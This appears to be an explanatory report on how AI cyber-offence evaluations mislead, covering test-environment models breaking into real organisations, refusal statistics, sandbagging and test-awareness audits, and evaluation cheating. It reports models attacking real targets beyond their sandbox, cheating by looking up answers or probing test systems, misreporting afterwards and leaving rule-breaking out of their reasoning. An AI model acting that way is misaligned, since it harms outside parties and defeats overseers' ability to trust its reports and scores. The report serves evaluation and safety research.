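Outside organisations have confirmed more of this incident than of any of the misuse cases. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and, as Fortune (2026) reports, disclosed it before knowing who was responsible. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

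Anthropic's incidents required less skill. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to enter the systems of three organisations after a test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Irregular, the contractor that built the environments, confirms in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the connection was open and that some models acted against real systems.

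One of the models was Claude Opus 4.7, whose cyber abilities Anthropic had tried to reduce during training. In four runs, it attacked the same company, obtained passwords and other credentials, and reached a database of real records. The training may have reduced its more advanced skills, but the model could still break into a weakly defended target.

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

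In AISI's July incident, by contrast, the most serious attempts failed. AISI counted 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI warns that some attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

None of these incidents shows what an ordinary customer could do with the released models. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But testing without such safeguards did some harm to outsiders. For instance, a malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems.

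The incidents also delayed testing and research. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, and OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls. Anthropic at first treated its incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded clear evidence that their targets were real. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to stop when its targets turn out to be real.

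Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Fortune reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with a model from a leading American developer, but the model's cyber restrictions interfered, so Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

### Attempts that nobody counts

Accounts of real attacks rarely include the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. If a developer describes 20 successful break-ins, the attackers may have tried 40 times, for a success rate of 50%, or 40,000 times, for a rate of 0.05%. Similarly, companies announce how many software flaws a model found, but seldom how much searching produced nothing. The curl result is an exception, because the maintainer published a disappointing outcome.

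Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six. Those six are about 0.004% of the runs, but this percentage isn't a success rate, because nothing suggests that most of the other runs tried to attack a real system. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four it had disclosed.

AISI's figures come closer to a usable rate. Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the 122 runs and acted against real targets in nine of those 43 (21%). That rate counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the test was sometimes set up wrongly.

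Published cases also leave out some successful attacks. A developer can look for misuse only on its own service, so it has no record of attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Victims may not notice an attack either. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July account, and neither had detected the intrusion. Published cases can therefore make AI-assisted attacks look both more reliable and rarer than they are.

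## Why a test score can mislead

A test score comes with a known number of attempts, unlike an account of a real attack, but it describes a model only under the conditions the tester chose. Those conditions can make the score understate or overstate what the model can do. Scores that are too low matter most when a developer claims that a model is weak at cyber offence, because they make the claim look better supported than it is.

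### Token budgets

An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, even if the agent was close to a solution. Scores on time-horizon tasks, which have a limit of 2.5 million tokens, therefore understate what models can do. AISI thinks performance would probably keep rising beyond the 100 million tokens it allows on its cyber ranges, especially for recent models.

AISI and Irregular measured how the token budget affects scores on their private cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. A tester who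 stopped at 2 million would report that the model nearly always fails.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

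Testers can check whether a budget was large enough by plotting the success rate against the tokens used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure how steeply the curve is still rising at the end:

growth per tenfold increase = (success at the full budget − success at half the budget) ÷ 0.301

Dividing the gain from doubling the number of tokens by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives the gain from a tenfold increase. If a model succeeds in 40% of attempts with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the 3-point gain corresponds to about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase.

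McFadyen and colleagues treat growth below 1 point as a sign that the curve has levelled off. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. But a gain of a third of a point from the last doubling is enough to exceed it, so some of the models may have had little left to gain.

A low score that stops rising as the model gets more tokens is much better evidence of weakness than a single low score. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, which suggests that it lacked the skill and that more tokens would not have helped. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

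Anthropic published no curve showing how Sonnet 5's success on its cyber tests changes with budget. It gives a limit of 300 turns for ExploitBench but no turn or token limit for the other three tests, so readers can't tell how many failed attempts ran out of turns or tokens. Producing a curve doesn't require extra runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower budgets to finished runs and counted how many would still have succeeded. Success on Cybench rose with budget, but larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work.

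Cost is a weak reason to keep budgets small. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. A full test of 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000 per model at that average. Irregular suggests another useful figure:

cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If each attempt costs $10, a model that succeeds in 4% of its attempts costs an average of $250 per success. Many attackers could afford that, even though a score of 4% looks weak in a table.

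### Simple harnesses and early stopping

A poor harness can hide ability, as a small budget can. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes an early test in which Meta gave two Llama 3 models a terminal and let them type one command at a time. Meta concluded that the models posed no risk for autonomous cyber operations, but acknowledged that it had given them minimal scaffolding. Researchers had used similarly simple harnesses to test whether models could find software flaws, and later work did substantially better.

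Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 on ExploitBench with the harness that Lee and Brumley built. It extended the time limit for each attempt from 5 hours to 12, so that the model would reach its turn limit first, but added nothing designed to raise the score. A standard harness makes models easier to compare, but the score then measures what Sonnet 5 can do with ordinary support, and a skilled attacker might build a better one. The OSS-Fuzz comparison is less direct because Anthropic notes that part of it comes from an older harness.

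Some agents also stop while they still have turns left. When Anthropic's harness sent Sonnet 5 messages to keep trying, its average on ExploitBench rose from 3.96 flags to 4.18. It never reached arbitrary code execution with or without the messages. Early stopping therefore explains very little of Sonnet 5's low score on that test, although the messages gave the model no extra turns, tools or information about its mistakes.

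The effect can be larger on tests outside cybersecurity. On five such tests, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit another answer after their first, and average scores rose by 6 to 17 points.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, reports an extreme case. Under one version of the instructions, xAI's model Grok 4.20 ended 18 of 23 hacking puzzles within six messages, and on 13 of them it never used a tool. The researchers read the transcripts, found no valid attempts, and left the run out of their results. From the score alone, Grok 4.20 would have seemed to have almost no cyber skill.

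### Refusals that look like inability

Developers train models to decline requests that look harmful, and a test of attack skills consists almost entirely of such requests. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that some models, including GPT-5.1 Codex Max, refused every time in one set of offensive tasks. Such a model scores zero on a test that counts only successes, however skilled it is.

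The wording of a task can also affect the score. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which participants defended systems. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests with the same meaning but without such words. Instructions for an exploit test can hardly avoid these words, so two tests of the same skill may produce different scores because they are worded differently.

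Refusals may have affected Sonnet 5's scores. In separate tests of cyber requests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the flaws and Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 65.2%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Sonnet 5 did better on the other three cyber tests, however.

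Sonnet 5 may have scored lower because it refused more often, or because it is worse at this kind of task. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the card that it had flagged the second half of the model's training run as unhealthy, which could have weakened some skills. The difference matters because an attacker who found a way to stop the refusals could use any skill the refusals had hidden, but not a skill the model lacked. Anthropic could have tested which explanation was right by publishing the number of refusals, or by running the cyber tests on a helpful-only version of the model, as it did for biology.

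### Sandbagging and test awareness

A refusal is visible in the transcript, but sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test, is harder to detect because it looks like a real attempt.

Anthropic checked Sonnet 5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in what it calls a lightweight audit. It examined transcripts from some of its dangerous capability tests and did not use measurements of the model's internal activity. It generally saw no sandbagging that would have changed the results. In the clearest case, a helpful-only version working on a biological test identified the task in its written reasoning as a likely safety test or benchmark, and considered giving a superficial answer. According to Anthropic, the model then rejected that plan and made a fuller attempt.

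The audit is less reassuring about cyber than about biology. Anthropic does not list the tests the audit covered, so it may not have covered any of the four cyber tests. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found no sandbagging, but notes that there was little internal use to examine.

To sandbag selectively, a model would have to recognise that someone was testing it. Anthropic measured this recognition in three ways, using simulated conversations and tasks that probe for bad behaviour:

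- It looked for written reasoning in which the model speculated that it was in a test. Clear signs appeared in about 6% of the transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, and Anthropic calls this a substantial increase.
- It compared the model's internal activity during tests with its activity during real coding work. To do so, it used patterns that earlier experiments had linked to the ideas of being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when watched.
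- After each transcript, it asked the model to rate from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the transcript came from a test.

For the internal patterns and the ratings, Anthropic calculated how often each measure would rank a test transcript above a real one. A result of 50% would be no better than chance. Both measures distinguished fully invented scenarios, in which another model simulated the user and the tools, from real transcripts. The internal patterns did not distinguish scenarios that Anthropic had built from real work sessions, and the ratings did not distinguish invented tasks run in a real coding environment.

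Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by using real tools and material from real work. This may not help much with exploit tests, because a request to take over a browser engine inside a container is plainly an exercise. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily hold back, and Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this recognition on behaviour.

The scores also can't show whether a model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. A model that sandbagged on cyber tests would do well at coding and poorly at exploitation. A developer that left out cyber training, or reduced the skill on purpose, would expect the same pattern. No published evidence suggests that Sonnet 5 sandbagged on its cyber tests, but its low scores don't count against the possibility.

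### Known solutions and weak graders

A test score can also overstate a model's ability. Many cyber tests use old contest puzzles or publicly documented security flaws, so a model may have read the solution during training and recall it without having the skill the task is meant to measure. This is hard to detect because a remembered solution can consist of the same commands as an original one.

Kouremetis and colleagues used 23 Cybench puzzles from contests held between 2022 and 2024. Participants have published solutions to puzzles like these, so a model may have seen solutions in training. The researchers cite an argument that only live, unreleased puzzles can solve this problem for good. AISI and Irregular keep tasks private for this reason, but outsiders then can't check them for other faults.

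A grader can also accept work that doesn't show the skill being tested. Kouremetis and colleagues cite BenchJack, an audit that found an agent could get near-perfect scores on most of ten well-known agent tests without solving a single task. They also cite work on CVE-Bench, a test built on published software flaws, in which tighter design reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. ExploitBench guards against false passes with hidden random values that the agent must obtain.

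Stricter grading has its own problem, because a real attacker doesn't care whether the tester intended a method. AISI avoided part of this problem in its newest range, a better-defended network where it deliberately planted no route for the attacker to find, so there was no intended solution for anyone to write up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

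### Cheating

Agents sometimes look for the answer instead of doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined this and counted an action as cheating if it fell outside the scope of the task or broke a stated rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

AISI had another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and flag any attempt. The institute refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed some, so AISI treats its rates as lower limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models with 475 runs each:

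| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably too large to be chance, but the gaps between neighbours could be. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a lot.

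Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. Mistakes like this can also lower a score, since every honest attempt at an impossible task fails.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

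The models' written reasoning was not reliable either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because the model determines when to reason in writing. A model that leaves rule-breaking out of its written reasoning might also leave out deliberate underperformance, which weakens any sandbagging audit that relies on transcripts.

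These rates count attempts, but most readers of a score want to know how many successes were false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the system cards and technical reports of seven developers. Four of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) report on cyber capability, but none described checking those results for cheating.

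Their own study shows how much difference such a check can make. They ran 22 models on the 23 Cybench puzzles with web access, under three sets of instructions. One set did not mention cheating, another forbade it, and the strictest listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program searched every transcript for cheating. A human reviewer then checked the actions they had flagged and settled any remaining disagreements between them.

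When models were not told to avoid searching for solutions, 78 of 210 successes (37.1%) involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench had found far lower rates, including one of 3.4%. The rates differ partly because Kouremetis and colleagues counted any web search aimed at a solution as cheating. A success that involved such a search is weak evidence of hacking skill, but calling it cheating is harsh when no instruction ruled it out.

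| Model | Puzzles passed, no instruction | Of these, without cheating | Puzzles passed, strictest instruction | Of these, without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Sonnet 5 originally solved 9 puzzles, but only 3 without cheating, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated threefold. When cheating was forbidden, it solved 10 cleanly. It had apparently looked up answers to puzzles it could solve by itself, so the original 9 was close to its real ability, and 3 would have been a serious underestimate.

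Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four puzzles by chance. The rise from 3 clean solutions to 10 is larger than that, but chance could explain the difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under the strictest instruction (10 against 14).

Even under the most strictly worded instructions, eight models still had at least one cheated success. Kouremetis and colleagues also recommend controls on the test environment. AISI had given agents internet access because attackers have it. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its tighter internet controls, monitoring during runs and redesigned tests. Less internet access should give agents fewer chances to look up answers, but it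 may also lower scores earned without cheating, because it removes a tool that a real attacker would use.

### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

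| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate from this single set of runs is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success may credit the model with tasks it cannot solve. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task without cheating, which Sonnet 5's Cybench results suggest is often false. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that determine the estimate.

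METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A developer that quoted only the 11.3-hour figure would be following METR's standard method but would give readers far too much confidence in the number.

### Which errors matter for a claim of low capability

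Repeating a test many times reduces chance error but doesn't correct a mistake that affects every run. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploit in 410 ExploitBench runs, half of which included messages telling it to keep trying. If the runs were independent, this would put its true success rate below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to runs of 300 turns in that harness, with whatever refusals the model made. The budget, the harness and refusals are therefore the main concerns when judging a claim that a model can't do something, and false successes are a minor one.

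Anthropic's main claim is a comparison between Sonnet 5 and stronger models, so an error matters less if it affects them all equally. Small token budgets probably make the gap look too small, because AISI found that stronger models gain more from extra tokens. With a larger budget, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 would probably both show more ability, and Sonnet 5 would still be behind. Cheating could widen the measured gap if the stronger model found more answers online, so testers need to apply the same checks to every model.

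Refusals are the bigger problem when comparing models, because developers train some models to refuse more than others. A model that refuses more will look weaker than an equally skilled model that refuses less. Refusals are also one of the easiest score-lowering errors for a developer to measure, since it already has the transcripts and can count how many failed attempts contain a refusal.

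## How smaller models reach the agentic performance of larger ones

The other half of Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 5 is that it works by itself at a level that recently needed a larger model. This half is easier to check because developers publish many more results on general work than on cyberattacks. Anthropic had made a similar claim about the previous model, Sonnet 4.6, saying it could handle tasks that had previously required an Opus-class model, according to Northeast Herald's *coding planning reasoning claude sonnet 4 6 does it all*.

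### What "smaller" means

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that a developer adjusts during training. Anthropic does not disclose this number for its models. Its page for developers, *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, describes the newest Sonnet by its speed, price and context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Outsiders therefore have to judge size from the product tier, the price or the speed.

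Tier, speed and price are not reliable guides to a model's size. Within a generation, Sonnet is the faster and cheaper tier and Opus the one for harder work, but a new Sonnet could have more parameters than an old Opus. Speed depends on the hardware as well as the model. Prices also change for commercial reasons while the model stays the same. Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens and planned to raise these prices to $3 and $15 in September, but then made the introductory prices permanent.

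Outsiders can therefore check that Sonnet 5 costs less than Opus 4.8, but not that it is smaller. The evidence about size is better for models with public files. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several general measures.

### Sonnet 5 on general tasks

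A useful way to compare the three models is to ask how much of the distance between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 Sonnet 5 has covered:

share of gap closed = (Sonnet 5 − Sonnet 4.6) ÷ (Opus 4.8 − Sonnet 4.6)

Most of the scores below come from Anthropic's system card. The Opus 4.8 scores for SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

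| Test | Task | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing problems in real software projects | 58.1% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 46% |
| CursorBench | Coding tasks from users of the code editor Cursor | 49% | 61.2% | 63.8% | 82% |
| Toolathlon | Office and web tasks across 32 applications | 49.4% | 54.3% | 59.9% | 47% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 46.8% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 95% |
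| USAMO 2026 | Proofs from a school mathematics olympiad | 55.0% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 59% |

Sonnet 5 improved on every test but closed only about half the gap on two of the three agentic ones. Anthropic's announcement calls the model's performance "close to that of Opus 4.8". The system card is more cautious and says Sonnet 5 trails the Opus and Mythos models "in almost all cases".

The clearest exceptions are in office work. On GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, Sonnet 5 is rated 1618 and Opus 4.8 is rated 1615, a statistical tie. The two also tie on a finance test and on AA-Briefcase, a test of long projects with thousands of source files. On all three tests, at least part of the score comes from graders comparing two pieces of work. Graders can prefer one report to another even when both are flawed, whereas an exploit is judged by whether it works.

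Sonnet 5 is only slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 at computer use. In OSWorld-Verified, where the agent operates a real desktop with mouse and keyboard for up to 100 steps, Sonnet 5 completed 81.2% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed 78.5%. Anthropic had earlier published a lower score for Sonnet 4.6, but retested it after fixing a fault in the zoom tool and allowing the model more text per turn. If Anthropic had compared Sonnet 5 with the old score, some of the apparent progress would have come from these changes to the harness.

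Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures coding work at a command line. Sonnet 5 scored 80.4% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.0%, but Anthropic ran Sonnet 5 at a higher effort setting, which allows more reasoning. The difference at equal effort may be smaller.

Anthropic also corrected its results on agentic search. BrowseComp tests how well an agent can find facts that are hard to locate on the web. The chart in the launch announcement was based on a simpler method than the one in the system card and underestimated Sonnet 5. Anthropic replaced it the same day. With the standard method, Sonnet 5 scored 84.7% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.2%. According to The Decoder, the correction put Sonnet 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and widened its lead over Sonnet 4.6.

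The system card adds that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 have comparable accuracy on BrowseComp at a given cost per task. Sonnet 5 is cheaper per token but uses more tokens to reach the same accuracy, so choosing it saves a customer little on this benchmark.

Anthropic's claim concerns the larger models of "just a few months ago", so Opus 4.8 is a stricter comparison than the claim requires. On the finance test, Sonnet 5 also ties with the older Opus 4.7. On Toolathlon, however, it scores below even Opus 4.6 (54.3% against 56.8%), though with 324 attempts per model that difference could be due to chance. The claim holds for office work and search, but it is only partly true of coding and tool use, where Sonnet 5 has come much closer to the larger models without always matching them.

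### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Developers have published several ways to improve a smaller model's performance. One is distillation, in which a developer trains the smaller model on text written by a stronger one. The developer collects tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs, and has the stronger model solve them. The developer then discards solutions that fail a check and keeps the rest, including the reasoning and any tool commands. The smaller model is trained to predict this text token by token, so it learns from good solutions that it would rarely have produced by itself.

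In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with larger models, mainly R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of the same size, without examples from R1, and that model solved only 47.0%. These were mathematics problems with short answers, so the result may not hold for agents that work over hundreds of steps.

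Anthropic has disclosed that Sonnet 5's training data includes text from other models. That text could come from distillation of an Opus or Mythos model, but it could also be invented practice tasks or rewritten web pages. Distillation is a reasonable inference, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that competitors might use this method. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet with classifiers that stop people from extracting its reasoning. In August, researchers had decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from public records of agents running on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

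### Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. The developer supplies a task, some tools and a way to check the result. If the task is to fix a bug, the tools may be a terminal and a file editor, and the check may be a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The model tries the task several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely. The developer repeats this over many tasks. The model can learn to read an error message, test its own work and recover from a mistake, even if nobody has written out how.

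In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) first trained an open model with 72 billion parameters on its own successful attempts. It then solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. Reinforcement learning raised this to 39%, without a stronger model as a teacher. The model stayed the same size, so the whole gain came from training. Sonnet 5, a later model, scores 85.2% on the same test.

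Anthropic's system card analyses Sonnet 5's reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, so it is publicly known that Anthropic used this method to train the model. How much of Sonnet 5's improvement came from practice with terminals and browsers can only be inferred. Measuring this would require a second version of the model trained without that practice.

### More reasoning at run time

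After training, a developer can also let a model do more work on each task, such as writing out more reasoning, checking its answer or trying another approach. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how reasoning models do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them. AISI found the same pattern on cyber tasks when it tested models with larger token budgets.

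Anthropic has disclosed more about this mechanism than about the others. Customers can choose among several effort levels for Sonnet 5, and Anthropic publishes charts of the model's score against its cost at different levels. Most headline scores come from the maximum level. At launch, Anthropic raised customers' usage limits because the higher levels use more tokens.

On AA-Briefcase, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had statistically tied scores, but Sonnet 5 took 183 turns on average and Opus 4.8 took 55. Sonnet 5 appears to have made up for being less capable at each step by taking more than three times as many steps. This may suit a customer who cares about the result and isn't in a hurry.

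Generating more output doesn't always work. On OfficeQA, a test about old Treasury documents, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 reached the output limit before giving a final answer in roughly 9 to 15% of attempts, which counted as failures. In *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which he asked the next model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. At maximum effort, it used 128,000 tokens at a cost of $1.28 and produced no drawing. At the next lower effort level, it drew a good one for under 6 cents.

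The effect of longer reasoning is also hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because the training partly teaches models to use a long chain of reasoning well. Without that training, a model given more tokens may repeat itself without making progress.

### Harnesses that manage long contexts

An agent's history grows with every command it runs and every page it reads, until it no longer fits in the context window. A harness can use compaction, in which the model summarises the history once it reaches a certain length and continues from the summary. The harness can also delete old tool results, or let the model keep notes in a file. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that uses several tools and returns only the part of the output the model needs.

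In *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic reported tests of two of these techniques. Deleting old tool results improved performance on an internal test of agentic search by 29%, and adding a file for notes brought the improvement to 39%. In a web search task of 100 turns, deletion cut token use by 84%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the improvement is unsurprising because an agent that runs out of context can't finish its task.

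Anthropic has disclosed that it used such a harness for some of Sonnet 5's results. On BrowseComp, the model could use up to 10 million tokens, ten times its context window, and its history was compacted each time it reached 200,000 tokens. Several agents working together scored 86.6%, about two points more than a single agent. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, each attempt had five rounds. The agent began each round with an empty context and the code from the previous round. Sonnet 5 passed 76 to 86% of the hidden tests, compared with 52 to 74% for Sonnet 4.6 and 80 to 90% for Opus 4.8.

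The same harness can help both a weak model and a strong one, so it narrows the gap between them only if the weaker model gains more. The BrowseComp correction suggests that Sonnet 5 gained more than Sonnet 4.6, because its lead grew under the fuller method. Sonnet 5 may have been better at writing summaries it could work from, or at deciding what to search for next.

### What a run costs

The cost of a run is

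(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose an agent reads 1 million tokens and writes 100,000. With Sonnet 5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, this costs $2 + $1 = $3. With Opus 4.8, at $5 and $25, it costs $5 + $2.50 = $7.50. Opus 4.8 costs 2.5 times as much for the same tokens, so Sonnet 5 is no cheaper if it uses 2.5 times as many.

A fair comparison should include the cost of failed attempts. If the two models succeeded as often as they do on SWE-bench Pro, each success would cost $3 ÷ 0.632 = $4.75 with Sonnet 5 and $7.50 ÷ 0.692 = $10.84 with Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 would then lose its cost advantage if it used about 2.3 times as many tokens.

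Sonnet 5 may well exceed that on some tasks. On AA-Briefcase it took 3.3 times as many turns as Opus 4.8, and tokens can grow faster than turns because a simple harness sends the whole history back to the model each time. If every turn added the same amount of text, 183 turns would require about 11 times as much input as 55 turns. But compaction shortens the history, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price to reread stored text, and Sonnet 5's turns may be shorter. The real ratio could be anywhere between 3.3 and 11, and we would need published token counts to determine it. The Decoder warned at launch that Sonnet 5 might cost more per task than earlier Sonnet models for this reason.

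The system card's cost charts for two coding tests overstate what Sonnet 5 now costs. Anthropic calculated them at $3 and $15 per million tokens, and the current cost is a third lower.

### The falling cost of a given score

Sonnet 5's discount is small compared with the general fall in prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, David Roodman and Lynette Bye (2026) of Epoch AI measured the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. They found that this cost, which reflects how many tokens a model uses, has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents.

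At 13-fold per year, a $7.50 run would cost about 58 cents a year later. Prices would fall 2.5-fold, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, in

12 × ln 2.5 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 4.3 months

Anthropic claims that its model does the work of a larger one from "a few months ago" at 40% of the price. This is plausible partly because it is about what the trend would predict.

The rate varies a lot. Roodman and Bye found yearly falls of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a newly reached score falls fastest, by about 75-fold per year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Other estimates are even further apart. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of 10- to 1,000-fold in the price per token, depending on the level of performance, and another that found falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a harder one.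 CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, puts the fall over the previous year at about 30-fold.

Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, but not cyber tasks, and answering an exam question is a much shorter task than attacking a network. Roodman and Bye themselves warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real use. The 13-fold figure is a reason to expect that expensive cyber capabilities will become cheap, but it can't be used to predict how soon.

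### Whether general gains carry over to cyber offence

The four mechanisms could carry over to cyber offence differently. Distillation passes on the skills that appear in the examples, so a smaller model would learn to write exploits from a stronger one mainly if the examples included security work, which a developer can leave out. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming should improve the skills that attackers share with programmers, but it gives the model no practice in tasks such as getting around a browser's memory protections. Extra reasoning and better harnesses help with anything the model can already partly do, but they help less when it lacks a necessary skill. In ExploitBench, for example, Sonnet 5 gained very little from messages telling it to keep trying.

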